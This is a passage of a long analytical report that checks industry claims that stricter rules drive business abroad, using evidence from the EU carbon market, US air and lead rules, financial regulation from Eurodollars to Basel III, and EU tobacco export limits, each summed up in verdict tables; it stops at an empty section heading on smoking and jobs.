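The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, gave researchers a better case to study. It has capped the emissions of more than 12,000 power stations and factories. Each must hand in one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and companies can buy and sell permits.

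Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, used French government data on manufacturers from 1996 to 2012. The system covers only combustion plants above a certain size, so a company with one 25-megawatt plant and one 5-megawatt plant is in the system, while a similar company with two 15-megawatt plants is not. They paired 149 regulated companies with unregulated ones in the same industry that had been similar in 2000, and compared how the two companies in each pair changed.

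The regulated companies cut their emissions by 14% relative to their partners in 2005–07 and by 16% in 2008–12. Their output and employment did not detectably fall. They also spent more on equipment, including cleaner machinery, which suggests that they cut emissions by modernising rather than by outsourcing polluting production. Their imports rose by an estimated 4.5%, but the estimate was imprecise, and the true change could have been anything from a fall to a rise of nearly 19%. Even a 19% rise would explain only about a tenth of the reduction in emissions per euro of value added.

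This evidence has two gaps. Colmer and colleagues could not study companies that closed, and the campaigners had predicted factory closures. When the researchers compared only the most closely matched companies, the sample shrank by almost half and the results were no longer statistically significant.

*Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) examined trade between countries and found no evidence of leakage in the value of trade or in the carbon emitted to make the traded goods. But its data covered only 2004, 2007 and 2011. Permits had become almost worthless by the end of 2007, so one of the two years after the scheme's launch was a poor test.

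Kuusi and Wang did find leakage in data on 60 countries from 2000 to 2018. They estimate that the carbon market made the EU's imports 4% more carbon-intensive. They also cite the study closest to a direct test of the 1997 predictions, by Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, who compared countries that had accepted Kyoto limits with countries that had not. Aichele and Felbermayr estimate that by 2007 the limits had raised the first group's imports from the second by 8%, and the carbon intensity of those imports by 3%.

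Both results may partly reflect other causes. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just as countries were ratifying Kyoto, and its exports soared for reasons unrelated to carbon. Aichele and Felbermayr tried to separate the two effects statistically, but they may not have fully succeeded. In the carbon market, permits were cheap for most of the years that Kuusi and Wang studied, so either industry is surprisingly sensitive to a low carbon price or something else contributed to the 4%.

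Studies of multinationals also tend to find effects that are small but not always zero. Researchers who tracked where multinationals produced their emissions from 2007 to 2014 found no significant shift away from Europe. German companies hardly changed their foreign investment. Italian companies opened few new sites abroad in response to the carbon market, but they expanded production at their existing foreign subsidiaries, especially in heavily traded industries.

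European prices were also lower than those in the American forecasts. The Charles River figure of $200 to $350 was per ton of carbon, which produces 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide when burned, so it equals about $55 to $95 per ton of carbon dioxide. European permits briefly cost €30 in 2006 and 2008 and sold for €8 to €15 for much of the period to 2012. They cost about €80 by January 2022, but the data in these studies end before then.

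### Why free permits complicate the result

European manufacturers did not pay those modest prices in full, because governments gave them most of their permits for free, partly to stop them from leaving.

A factory that emits 100,000 tonnes a year when permits cost €30 a tonne would pay €3 million without free permits. If the government gives it 90,000 permits, it has to buy only 10,000, for €300,000. It still has a reason to cut emissions, because it gains €30 for each tonne it avoids, by buying one fewer permit or selling a spare one. This is why Colmer and colleagues set the free permits aside in their main analysis, and why it makes sense that emissions fell.

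But free permits do affect the decision to move, because a company that closes the factory normally loses them. By moving to a country without a carbon price, it would avoid a cost of €3 million but give up permits worth €2.7 million, so it would gain only €300,000 a year. If a study finds that few companies left under these conditions, we still don't know how many would leave if they had to pay the full €3 million.

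One study suggests that the payment was unnecessary. Kuusi and Wang describe a working paper comparing industries that only just qualified for extra free permits after 2013 with industries that narrowly missed out. The permits made little difference to trade. However, industries near the cut-off are only moderately exposed, and steel is far above it, so the comparison is weak evidence of what steelmakers would do without the extra permits.

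The campaigners of 1997 can fairly reply that industry stayed in Europe because Europe did not impose the cost they had warned about. That supports their forecast that such a cost would drive industry abroad. It gives less support to their conclusion that America should reject the treaty, because Europe accepted the limits and still protected its industries exposed to foreign competition.

### What became of American industry without the treaty

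The United States never applied Kyoto, so nobody can check the Argonne forecasts directly. American aluminium smelters made 3.6 million tonnes of metal in 1997 and 1.7 million in 2010, according to the US Geological Survey. Output fell by more than half without any national limit on carbon, mainly because electricity was cheaper elsewhere and China had built a huge smelting industry.

If the Senate had ratified the treaty, the forecast that smelters would close would have looked largely right, and most people would have blamed the treaty. Like the smelter forecast, the German forecasts about REACH blamed a rule for losses that would have happened anyway.

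### Cases where production did move

American air pollution law provides better evidence for the industry's side. The Clean Air Act imposed stricter rules in counties with dirty air, which let researchers compare companies by how many of their plants were in those counties. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, made this comparison using data on American multinationals from 1966 to 1999, and found that the law led regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

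The 9% is a share of these companies' foreign output, which for most is smaller than their domestic output. A company that produced $80 million of goods in America and $20 million abroad would have added $1.8 million of foreign output, equal to about 2% of its American production. Heavily regulated companies did not favour developing countries, which makes it less likely that they were looking for the weakest rules. However, a company can escape a particular costly American rule by expanding in Canada or Germany.

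*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson, 2012) measured productivity using about 1.2 million yearly records of American plants from 1972 to 1993. Polluting plants under the stricter rules produced 2.6% less from the same labour, materials and equipment. Correcting for price changes and plant closures raised the estimated loss to 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year, equal to 8.8% of manufacturing profits.

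These costs are large, and companies could hardly have invented them. But the comparison was with other American plants, so it does not show how much business went abroad. It also leaves out the value of cleaner air, because spending money to emit less smoke does not make a plant produce more steel.

The clearest case of relocation involves old car batteries. Recyclers melt them down for their lead, which releases lead dust that damages children's brains. In 2008 the EPA cut the limit for lead in outdoor air to a tenth of its previous level, effective January 2009. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found that airborne lead then fell sharply near the affected American plants, most of which recycled batteries. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose, and Mexican recyclers expanded.

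Low birthweight became more common near the Mexican plants, according to NBER's *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico* (2021). So the rule moved part of the harm to another country, as the unions had said a climate treaty would.

Battery recycling had almost everything that makes relocation easy. Controlling lead dust is a large expense for a smelter, trucks can carry used batteries across the border, and Mexico already had recyclers working under looser rules. Recovered lead is the same metal wherever it comes from, so American battery makers had no reason to prefer the domestic product. Few industries combine all of these conditions, and Tanaka and colleagues note that there had been little evidence of such shifts from rich to poor countries. The American government could have addressed the problem without weakening the limit by allowing exports of used batteries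 only to recyclers with comparable pollution controls.

### Europe's charge on imported carbon

Free permits reduce the incentive to leave, but governments lose the revenue from selling them. Free permits also become scarcer as the cap on emissions falls. The EU has therefore begun to replace them with a border measure, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism.

An importer must buy certificates for the emissions from making the goods, at the price of a European permit, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. Once the system is fully in force, with permits at €80, a tonne of foreign steel that caused two tonnes of emissions will cost the importer an extra €160. If the producer has already paid €20 per tonne of emissions at home, the charge will be €120. European and foreign steelmakers will then bear the same carbon cost on steel sold in Europe, so a European company can't avoid that cost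 by moving its furnace abroad.

The charge addresses the complaint about exempt countries more directly than Byrd and Hagel's demand for a treaty that bound every country. The EU can impose it without China's consent, and it gives other governments a reason to tax carbon themselves, since otherwise the EU collects the money. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, though its permits cost much less than European ones.

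The charge has applied since 1 January 2026 to cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Its effect in the first year is small, because European producers lose 2.5% of their free permits in 2026 and importers get a reduction to match the free permits that remain. The free permits are due to end by 2034. In October 2025 the EU exempted companies that import less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year, which spared about 90% of importers but kept about 99% of the emissions covered. It also postponed the first sale of certificates to February 2027. Researchers will need several more years to find out whether the charge prevents leakage.

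Industry is divided over the border charge. Eurofer, which represents European steelmakers, supported a charge but wanted to keep free permits alongside it for longer. It reasonably objects that the charge helps only with sales inside Europe, while free permits lower the cost of all the steel a company makes, including what it sells in Turkey or America. Companies that use steel worry that a foreign rival can buy untaxed steel, turn it into machine parts and ship those to Europe without paying the charge. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the charge to about 180 such products. Fertiliser makers welcomed the charge, but farmers' groups objected to paying more for fertiliser.

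Foreign governments have called the EU's carbon border charge protectionism, and Russia began a case against it at the World Trade Organization in 2025. The EU designed the charge to treat foreign and domestic producers alike, but no trade court has yet decided whether it does.

### Verdicts by sector

| Sector and rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| American aluminium, steel, cement and chemicals under Kyoto | Never tested | The United States withdrew, and aluminium output more than halved anyway |
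| Most European manufacturing under the carbon market | False | Regulated French companies cut emissions without a detectable loss of output or jobs |
| European steel, cement and aluminium under the carbon market so far | Partly true at most | Some researchers find slightly dirtier imports, but free permits covered most of the cost |
| The same industries paying the full carbon price | Never tested | Free permits last until 2034, and the border charge has only just begun |
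| American multinationals under the Clean Air Act | Partly true | They expanded abroad by a modest amount, and not especially in poor countries |
| American battery recycling under the 2009 lead limit | True | Used batteries went to Mexico, and so did some of the harm |

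## Finance: whether business moves to the most lenient centre

A bank can move a deposit abroad just by recording it in the books of a foreign office, which takes even less effort than trucking used batteries to Mexico. If lenient rules attract business anywhere, they should do so in finance, and in the 1960s they did.

### How the dollar market moved to London

A Eurodollar is a dollar deposit in a bank outside the United States. From the 1930s, the Federal Reserve's Regulation Q capped the interest American banks could pay on savings. Congress wanted to stop banks from outbidding one another for deposits and then taking risks to earn the money back, so the cap was a safety rule. American banks also had to hold part of each deposit in reserve, where it earned nothing. Neither rule applied to dollars deposited in London.

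In this illustration, the cap is 4%, the reserve is 10% of each deposit, and a bank needs to keep $1.40 of its annual earnings on each $100 deposited.

| Interest rate on loans | New York bank earns | New York depositor gets | London bank earns | London depositor gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $5.40 | $4.00 | $6.00 | $4.60 |
| 8% | $7.20 | $4.00 | $8.00 | $6.60 |

At the lower rate, London's only advantage is having no reserve requirement. At the higher rate, the New York bank could afford to pay $5.80, but the cap prevents it. So the incentive to move grew whenever interest rates rose.

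In *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital* (2007), Walter Wriston, a former head of Citibank, suggests that the cap may have triggered the first truly global market. He adds that the Bank of England left Eurodollars alone even when the authorities restricted the use of sterling.

A US tax then pushed bond business to London as well. In July 1963 President Kennedy proposed a tax of up to 15% on foreign securities bought by Americans, to keep dollars at home. Henry Alexander, the chairman of the bank Morgan Guaranty, reportedly told colleagues that it would drive the business to London. Foreign companies and governments that had borrowed in New York began issuing dollar bonds in London instead, and the market grew quickly.

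The American rules were not the only cause. Schenk, in *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London*, finds that the market began in mid-1955 at the Midland Bank, which was responding to high interest rates, British banks' self-imposed restrictions and changes in the currency market. London bankers had already arranged their first big dollar bond a few weeks before Kennedy proposed his tax. But Schenk concludes that London's main competitive advantage was its regulatory environment, as the competitiveness argument would predict.

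The shift to London hurt New York more than it hurt New York's banks. Citibank and its rivals opened London branches and took a large share of the new market, so much of the profit still went to American shareholders. In 1969, when market rates rose well above the cap, the big American banks borrowed billions of dollars back from those branches. By then the cap did little to restrain them. The United States dropped the tax in 1974 and phased out most of the caps by 1986, but London kept its lead.

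### Derivatives and the threat to leave

By the 1990s people were making the same prediction about derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. In a typical swap, one type of derivative, a company pays another a fixed rate of interest and receives a variable one. Companies trade some derivatives on exchanges and negotiate the rest privately, or "over the counter".

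In 1998 Brooksley Born, the head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, proposed that her agency supervise the private derivatives market. Other regulators and the industry objected that this could drive an $80 trillion business to unregulated places overseas, according to American Banker's *Capital Briefs Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone*. That autumn Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. Senator Richard Lugar later told a U.S. Senate hearing that he had asked for an official study after this turmoil, partly because Born's agency seemed ready to regulate alone.

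In its 1999 study, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act*, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets warned that legal uncertainty could damage American leadership by "driving transactions off-shore". It recommended excluding most financial derivatives between sophisticated parties from the law that Born's agency enforced. The signatories were the Treasury secretary, Lawrence Summers, the Federal Reserve chairman, Alan Greenspan, and the heads of two market regulators, including Born's successor.

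The uncertainty was a real problem, because if a court decided that a swap was really a futures contract, which the law required people to trade on an exchange, the losing party might be able to refuse to pay. But Congress could also have removed the uncertainty by declaring swaps legal and having a regulator supervise them. The $80 trillion was also much more than the parties would pay each other, because it was the notional amount, the sum on which the payments are calculated. Two companies that swap interest on $100 million, at rates one percentage point apart, exchange only $1 million a year.

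The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 broadly followed the recommendations. The Congressional Research Service report *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* describes how both industry groups seeking change presented themselves as vulnerable to foreign competition.

The new law did not put New York ahead. By the middle of the decade, Europe earned 56% of the world's $52 billion in derivatives revenue, and the United States led only in commodity derivatives. These figures come from *Sustaining New York's and the US' Global Financial Services Leadership*, which the consultancy McKinsey wrote in 2007 for New York Mayor Michael Bloomberg and Senator Charles Schumer. McKinsey attributed Europe's lead to London's friendlier regulators and easier immigration. Washington had removed the threat of regulation to keep the business, but within seven years the industry was citing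 London's lead to ask for further changes.

We can't know what Born's plan would have done, but Congress later tried something similar. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 made dealers report their swaps and put many of them through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. If regulation drove swaps abroad, America's share of trading should have fallen. In surveys by the Bank for International Settlements, the American share of private trading in interest-rate derivatives was 24% in 2010, 23% in 2013, 41% in 2016 and 32% in 2019.

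Some business did move after American rules pushed swaps onto electronic platforms. Bank of England researchers found that dealers shifted most of their euro swap trading with one another to their European offices. Trading in dollar swaps mostly stayed where it was. Each centre's share of trading also depends on whose interest rates are moving, so the surveys can rule out a mass departure but not a modest one.

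### New York's lost listings

In 2002, after the collapse of Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's safeguards against accounting errors and fraud, and an outside auditor to check the assessment. Foreign companies with shares on American exchanges must also comply, but they can avoid the Act by listing elsewhere. Z/Yen's *Market of Markets* records that Ken Livingstone, the mayor of London, went to New York looking for business and gave his city's competitive advantage as "Sarbanes-Oxley".

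Zingales, Glauber and colleagues (2006), in *Interim Report of the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation*, examined companies that first sold shares to the public outside their home country. By value, the proportion of these sales made in America fell from 50% in 2000 to 5% in 2005. Foreign companies still raised equity in America, but mostly through private sales to big investors, which are exempt from Section 404. In 2005 they raised $53.2 billion this way and $4.7 billion in public sales. That pattern fits the complaint about regulation, though Zingales and colleagues also blamed lawsuits and the growth of foreign markets.

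The committee had 22 members, among them the heads of the accounting firms PwC and Deloitte, the president of the New York Stock Exchange and the vice chairman of Lehman Brothers. It proposed that Congress consider limiting auditors' liability, which would have helped the two accounting firms. But the committee was more moderate than its critics implied. It wanted cheaper enforcement of Sarbanes-Oxley without changing the law, and it asked for stronger voting rights for shareholders. Barbara Roper, an investor advocate, replied that adopting every proposal would do nothing meaningful to reverse the trend (Consumer Federation of America's *Reaction of CFA's Barbara Roper to Recommendations of the Committee* (2006)).

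In their foreword to the McKinsey report, Bloomberg and Schumer warned that New York would no longer be the world's financial capital within ten years if America did nothing. McKinsey's evidence came largely from interviews and surveys of financial executives, who had a direct interest in lighter rules. Some harder evidence came from employment figures, which showed that London's financial workforce grew by 4.3% from 2002 to 2005 while New York's shrank by 0.7%. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson joined the push for lighter rules. In effect, the campaigners wanted New York to become like London (KENW's *London Is Eating New York's Lunch* (2012)).

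### Testing the claim about listings

The economists Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2007), in *Has New York Become Less Competitive in Global Markets?*, asked whether New York was failing to attract companies that it would have attracted in the 1990s. A fall in listings doesn't settle this. They compared the fall to tourism, where St. Moritz may lose visitors and Nice may gain them simply because the season has changed.

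One study counted the foreign listings in New York and London at the end of each year from 1990 to 2005. New York's main exchanges had 894 foreign listings in 1998 and 884 in 2005, according to exchange statistics. Over the same period, foreign listings on London's Main Market fell from 466 to 334. All of London's growth came from its Alternative Investment Market (AIM), a lightly regulated exchange for small companies, which had 220 foreign listings by 2005. The typical foreign company joining AIM had assets of $11.5 million, while the typical one joining a New York exchange had more than $600 million. No company that listed on the New York Stock Exchange was as small as the typical AIM newcomer.

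Doidge and colleagues then worked out which kinds of company had listed abroad between 1990 and 2001, using a formula based on traits such as size, sales growth, debt, ownership and the legal protection of shareholders at home. They applied the formula to companies that existed from 2002 to 2005 to predict how many would have been listed if companies still chose as they had before. The formula predicted that at most 3.7% of eligible companies would be on New York's exchanges in 2002, but 7.2% were. London had fewer than predicted. They concluded that new listings had slowed because fewer companies had the traits that make a foreign listing worthwhile.

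Before 2002, investors valued foreign companies listed in New York about 17.5% more highly than similar companies without a foreign listing. Afterwards the premium was 14.3%, a drop that could easily be chance. A London listing brought no such premium. The likely reason is that accepting strict American rules reassures investors that a company's controlling owner will not take their money. A safety rule can therefore be part of what customers pay for.

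The result has weak points. When the economists based their formula on 1997–2001 alone, New York had fewer listings than predicted in 2004 and 2005, although London's shortfall grew as well. Their counts also include companies that had listed long before the Act and could not easily escape it. Until March 2007, a foreign company that left an American exchange often remained under American securities law. Once regulators relaxed that rule, departures rose from 30 in 2006 to 56 in the first ten months of 2007, according to *Competitiveness of U.S. public equity market still declining* (Investment Executive, 2007). The economists also mostly studied companies whose shares already traded at home, while the committee had counted first-time sales of shares. The published version, *Has New York become less competitive than London in global markets?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2009), kept the main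 conclusion.

Other researchers found some damage. Litvak (2007), in *Long-Term Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Cross-Listing Premia*, compared foreign companies subject to the Act with similar ones outside it, and found that the premium fell in the year the Act passed. Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008), in *Regulation and Bonding*, included the small companies that Doidge and colleagues had mostly left out. They found that large companies chose between New York and London as they had before the Act. Small ones became less likely to choose the American exchange Nasdaq over AIM, probably because compliance does not cost a small company much less than a large one.

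Piotroski and Srinivasan estimated that America lost companies worth about $36.5 billion to London. Other companies worth about $24.6 billion, nearly all from emerging markets, listed in America even though their characteristics suggested they would list in London. The net loss was about $12 billion, roughly the value of one large company.

The ten-year forecast did not come true. In a survey published in January 2020, financial professionals put New York ahead of London (Markets Media's *New York Beats London As Global Financial Hub* (2020)). The same survey rated Britain's financial rules the most favourable in the world, but they were not enough to keep London in front after Brexit had hurt it.

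### "Light touch" and the crisis

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had a legal duty to consider the country's competitive position when it regulated. Ministers were proud of the resulting system. In 2006 Ed Balls, a Treasury minister, said it gave the industry "a huge competitive advantage".

British banks began to fail the next year, and Parliament's Treasury Committee later concluded in *Banking Crisis* that the FSA had "failed dreadfully" in supervising them. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, told the committee that politicians had pressed it to be less "heavy and intrusive". He said that nobody had pressed it to look harder at banks' business models (Corporate Law and Governance, 2009).

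Turner gave a fuller explanation in *The Turner Review*, which the FSA published in March 2009. He called "light touch" a caricature, because the FSA had always had rules and enforced them. Its mistake, he argued, was to believe that markets mostly correct themselves and that a bank's managers can judge its risks better than an official can. Supervisors therefore checked whether a bank had proper procedures and seldom asked whether its strategy was dangerous. He also pointed out that American regulators had more than 30 examiners permanently inside a bank the size of Citibank, but were no better than the British at preventing failures. Canada supervised its banks much as Britain did and came through the financial crisis well.

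This evidence counts against the simple story that London's leniency caused the crisis. Still, it is hard for a supervisor to tell a profitable bank to shrink while ministers boast about the industry's growth. In a magazine interview in the summer of 2009, Turner said the FSA should be very wary of treating London's competitiveness as a major aim. Parliament dropped the FSA's duty to consider competitiveness when it replaced the agency. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the industry after traders rigged a key interest rate, argued that high standards could help London succeed.

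### Winning the business and paying for the losses

American officials had worried about losing derivatives business to London. The case of the insurer AIG shows why a trading desk's location is a poor guide to the national interest. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products ran much of its credit derivatives business from London. The subsidiary sold credit default swaps, in which the seller collects a regular fee and promises to pay if a bond defaults. By the end of 2007 it had sold protection on more than $500 billion of debt, including about $78 billion of complex securities, many backed by risky American mortgages.

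The contracts required AIG to hand over collateral if the securities lost value or its own credit rating fell. In September 2008 rating agencies were about to downgrade the company, and it did not have the cash to meet the collateral demands. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion, and the American government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion. London had gained the jobs and the office rents, but the losses went to the United States because AIG's American parent had guaranteed the subsidiary's debts.

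AIG had also lost billions by lending out securities that belonged to its American insurance companies, so the London office was not solely to blame. The government eventually got its money back with a profit, but nobody repaid the much larger cost of the recession.

A country can therefore lose business to a foreign centre and still have to pay when that business goes wrong. It can also win business that it would be better off without. McKinsey estimated that stopping the loss of market share would bring America an extra $15 billion to $30 billion in revenue in 2011. The higher figure is about 0.2% of that year's national output. In 2010 the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from the main financial centres, estimated that each extra percentage point in the yearly chance of a banking crisis costs an average of 0.2% of output a year if the economy recovers fully, and 0.6% if some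 of the damage is permanent. If looser rules won the whole $30 billion but made a crisis just one percentage point more likely each year, the country would at best break even.

Some of the markets McKinsey considered worth winning were the riskiest parts of finance. It saw America's 83% share of securitisation (packaging loans into bonds) as a strength, and expected Europe to catch up as its lenders adopted American terms for subprime borrowers. In *Sustaining New York's and the US' Global Financial Services Leadership*, McKinsey also urged regulators to consider competitiveness before adding American safeguards to Basel II, the international agreement on bank capital. Four banks had proposed an alternative to those safeguards. By the end of 2008, Washington Mutual had failed, Wachovia had agreed to an emergency sale, Citigroup had needed a government rescue, and only JP Morgan Chase was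 financially healthy.

### Forecasts of what Basel III would cost

After the crisis the Basel Committee wrote a stricter agreement, Basel III, which required banks to have more capital, the part of their funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses. A bank with $100 of loans and $3 of capital is insolvent if $4 of the loans go bad, while one with $7 survives. Basel III raised the minimum for the best kind of capital from 2% of a bank's risk-adjusted assets to 4.5%, plus a buffer of 2.5%.

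The Institute of International Finance, which represents big banks, predicted serious damage. Official bodies expected very little.

| Forecaster | Date | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of International Finance | June 2010 | Output in America, the euro area and Japan 3.1% lower by 2015, with 9.7 million fewer jobs |
| Institute of International Finance | September 2011 | Output 3.2% lower by 2015 in a slightly larger group of countries, with 7.5 million fewer jobs |
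| Official group of central banks and regulators | December 2010 | Output 0.22% lower at worst, after almost nine years |
| OECD economists | 2011 | Growth 0.05 to 0.15 percentage points a year slower |

Over five years the OECD figures total 0.25% to 0.75% of output, so the bankers' forecast was at least four times as high. The bankers had included other new rules and taxes besides Basel III. They also assumed that banks would have to raise capital quickly, from investors who would demand high returns, and would pass the cost on to borrowers. The official group allowed for a slow phase-in. Economists also expect shareholders to accept a lower return from a safer bank, which makes extra capital cheaper than it first appears.

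Actual growth can't show which forecast was right, because each forecast compared growth with and without the rules. The best evidence is the Basel Committee's December 2022 evaluation, which found that banks had become more resilient and found no considerable evidence that the rules had reduced lending or raised banks' cost of capital. The committee was evaluating its own rules, and very low interest rates had made it easier for banks to adjust. But the bankers' forecast depended on credit becoming much more expensive, and a change that large would have been hard to miss.

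An international agreement should weaken the complaint about foreign rivals, since their regulators have signed it too. Jamie Dimon, the head of JP Morgan Chase, still complained in 2011, when he called the Basel rules "blatantly anti-American" and suggested that the United States consider leaving the Basel group. He objected that the details favoured the kinds of asset that European banks held.

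### Regulators who cite one another

In 2023 Parliament gave British regulators an objective to support the country's international competitiveness and its growth over the medium to long term. The objective is secondary, so it ranks below keeping banks safe and protecting consumers, but it is stronger than the FSA's old duty to take competitiveness into account.

The last part of Basel III soon tested this. It changes how banks calculate their risks, especially on the securities and derivatives they trade. In July 2023 American regulators proposed a version that would have raised the biggest banks' capital requirements by about 16%. The banks' trade associations complained that it was stricter than the European and British versions. The next year the regulators cut the planned increase to about 9%, but they never adopted the proposal, and new leaders at the Federal Reserve started work on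 a new version in 2025.

Europe and Britain then cited the American delay as a reason for their own. The EU applied most of the package in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading, first to 2026 and then to 2027, so that its banks would not be at a disadvantage. The Bank of England postponed nearly the whole package to January 2027, citing uncertainty about America as well as competitiveness and growth. When the European Commission announced its second delay, it could cite delays in Britain as well as the United States.

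The EU's approach is easier to defend. A bank can shift a trade from Paris to New York far more easily than a mortgage, so the EU limited its delay to the part of the business that might leave. Britain also delayed rules for ordinary lending, where few customers would have gone abroad.

All three had signed the same agreement, and each then had a reason to wait for the others. The claim that rivals were not bound by the rules became true partly because regulators acted on it. The same could happen between the United States and China over AI. Another country's delay is a weak reason to loosen a rule if that country is also waiting for its rivals.

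By 2026 the pressure had spread to the authorities that write the detailed rules. Risk.net, the trade publication that ran *FSA chair blames government for light-touch regulation* after the crisis, reported that the EU's banking authority was looking for ways to make capital rules "competitive". It described one planned change to the trading rules as "US-inspired" and reported that a plan to give the EU's markets regulator a competitiveness mandate faced "an uphill battle".

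### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| American interest caps and capital taxes would send dollar business to London | True | The business moved and mostly stayed, though the market had begun for partly British reasons |
| Supervising private derivatives in 1998 would drive them overseas | Never tested | Congress excluded them, and stricter rules after 2010 moved some euro swaps but not the whole market |
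| Sarbanes-Oxley cost New York its foreign listings | Partly true | Some small companies chose London, but large ones chose much as before |
| New York would lose its place as financial capital within ten years without reform | False | Regulators made a few of the changes, Congress then tightened the rules, and New York still led in 2020 |
| Basel III and related rules would cut output by about 3% | False | The official evaluation found no considerable fall in lending |
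| Applying the last Basel III trading rules first would send trading abroad | Never tested | The EU and Britain postponed them |

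## Tobacco: export factories and smuggled cigarettes

Cigarette makers are a weaker example of the competitiveness argument than banks or chemical companies. For decades they defended themselves mainly by casting doubt on the science linking smoking to disease, and their economic arguments were mostly about jobs. When they warned about foreign rivals, they often meant their own factories abroad or smugglers.

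Those warnings still contain claims that can be checked. A threat to move a factory is a claim about relocation, and a warning about smugglers is a claim about rivals who don't follow the rules.

### Europe's limits on exported cigarettes

Europe had limited the tar in cigarettes sold there since the end of 1992, but companies could still make higher-tar ones for export. The European Union's *Directive 2001/37/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) lowered the limit to 10 milligrams of tar per cigarette and added limits for nicotine and carbon monoxide. It also extended the limits to exports, starting no later than January 2007.

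The rule gave companies a clear reason to move production, because a factory in Southampton could no longer make high-tar cigarettes for smokers in Asia, but a factory in Singapore could. In August 2000 the Tobacco Workers Alliance predicted that the rule would close British American Tobacco's (BAT) Southampton factory and cost up to 10,000 jobs across Britain (Dillon, 2000, *High-tar ban 'to cost Britain 10,000 jobs'*). The alliance added that companies had already said they would make the same cigarettes outside the EU, so foreign smokers would be no safer.

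BAT's chairman told the EU's health commissioner that thousands of British jobs were at stake. Frost (2001) reported that more than half of BAT's production, presumably in Europe, was export cigarettes that exceeded the new limits. The European Parliament wanted to give exporters six years to adjust, and the final law gave them most of that time.

The British government doubted the forecasts. Patricia Hewitt, a trade minister, told Parliament that the industry had predicted hundreds of thousands of job losses from the earlier tar limit and that "they did not materialise" (Hansard, 2000). She also pointed out that BAT itself said many foreign customers paid extra for cigarettes made in Britain. If so, the company would lose some of that extra revenue by leaving.

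BAT had written a study of the economic effects with trade unions. TobaccoTactics' *Industry Interference and the 2001 EU Tobacco Products Directive*, a summary of research by British universities, says the study exaggerated the job losses and ignored the health benefits. But the research also found that Philip Morris, which had less to lose, preferred to negotiate, while BAT and others with many European factories fought hard. BAT's threat therefore reflected a real difference in exposure, even if the numbers were inflated.

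### The court challenge

BAT and Imperial Tobacco challenged the directive in the British courts, which referred the case to the European Court of Justice. Most of their objections concerned the EU's legal powers and their trademarks. They also argued that the limits on exported cigarettes could not achieve their official purpose of stopping strong cigarettes from being smuggled back into Europe, because nearly all smuggled cigarettes came from factories outside the EU.

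In *The Queen v. Secretary of State* (2002), the European Court of Justice conceded much of this. It could not measure how many exported cigarettes came back, and it agreed that smugglers mainly wanted to avoid tax. But it upheld the limits because lawmakers had wide discretion and could reasonably expect the rule to help. The court did not need to decide whether factories would leave.

### What happened to the factories

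Several factories did close.

| Announced | Factory | Jobs | Where production went | Main reasons the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | BAT, Darlington | 490 | Southampton, after earlier moves abroad | Local manufacture in key markets, British costs |
| 2005 | BAT, Southampton | 530 | Partly Singapore and South Korea | Western European costs, local manufacture |
| 2005 | BAT, Dundalk (Ireland) | 66 | Elsewhere | The same, plus falling Irish sales |
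| 2006 | BAT, Zevenaar (Netherlands) | 570 | Germany and Poland | Concentrating its EU factories |
| 2014 | Japan Tobacco, Ballymena | 800 | Possibly Romania and Poland | Competition, taxes, illegal trade |

Southampton is the best test because the alliance had named it. According to British American Tobacco's *Factory Closures* (2005), the factory was making about 24 billion cigarettes a year, less than half its capacity. Eurofound's *British American Tobacco, Offshoring/Delocalisation in United Kingdom* (2005) records that BAT had decided a month earlier to move 6.2 billion of these to Asia, where an executive said costs were "far lower" and customers closer. After that move and the start of the export limits, BAT expected Southampton to make fewer than 14.5 billion.

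The move to Asia alone would have left production at 17.8 billion cigarettes, so the export limits removed at least another 3.3 billion, about a third of the expected fall. Their share could be larger, since BAT may have moved some brands to Asia partly to escape the limits. But even without the limits, the factory would have run at 36% of capacity. BAT mentioned the limits only in the notes to its announcement.

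BAT had spare capacity partly because it had bought Rothmans in 1999 and no longer needed both companies' factories. 4NI's *500 jobs go as BAT closes Darlington factory* reports that BAT was already shifting production to South Korea, Russia and Nigeria. Falling demand at home mattered at Dundalk, because higher taxes and a ban on smoking in public places had reduced Irish sales. It mattered little at Southampton, which exported about 90% of its output.

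The later closures fit the industry's forecast badly. When British American Tobacco (2006) proposed closing its Dutch factory, it moved the work to Germany and Poland, where the same limits applied. According to Eurofound, Japan Tobacco cited a newer EU tobacco directive when it closed its Ballymena factory, but it was considering moving the work to other EU countries. Like the studies of carbon prices, these cases suggest that companies often move for cheaper production rather than weaker rules.

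### Whether less smoking costs jobs

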